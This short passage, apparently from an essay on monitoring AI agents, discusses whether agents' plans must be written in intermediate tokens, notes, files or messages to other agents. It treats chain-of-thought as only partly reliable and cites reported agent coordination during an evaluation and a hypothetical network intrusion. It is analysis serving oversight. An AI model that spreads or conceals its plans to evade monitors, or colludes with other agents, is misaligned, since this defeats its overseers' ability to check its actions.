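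Carlsmith's criterion is whether an agent uses plans to pursue its objectives, even if it represents those plans only inside the network. Whether a plan is written down matters for monitoring, because a person or program can read a written plan before the agent acts on it. The evidence so far suggests that long plans have to be written somewhere, since models tested without intermediate tokens have looked only a few steps ahead. An attack lasting 15 hours takes far more steps than that, but the agent might spread its plan over notes, program files and messages to other agents. METR reported in August 2026 that agents had coordinated with one another during an evaluation.

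Reading such text is useful but not fully reliable, because intermediate tokens do not always describe how a model reached its decision. An agent that breaks into a network by following a routine may have no long-term plan to write down. It might note only which machine to try next, so a monitor also has to watch what the agent does.
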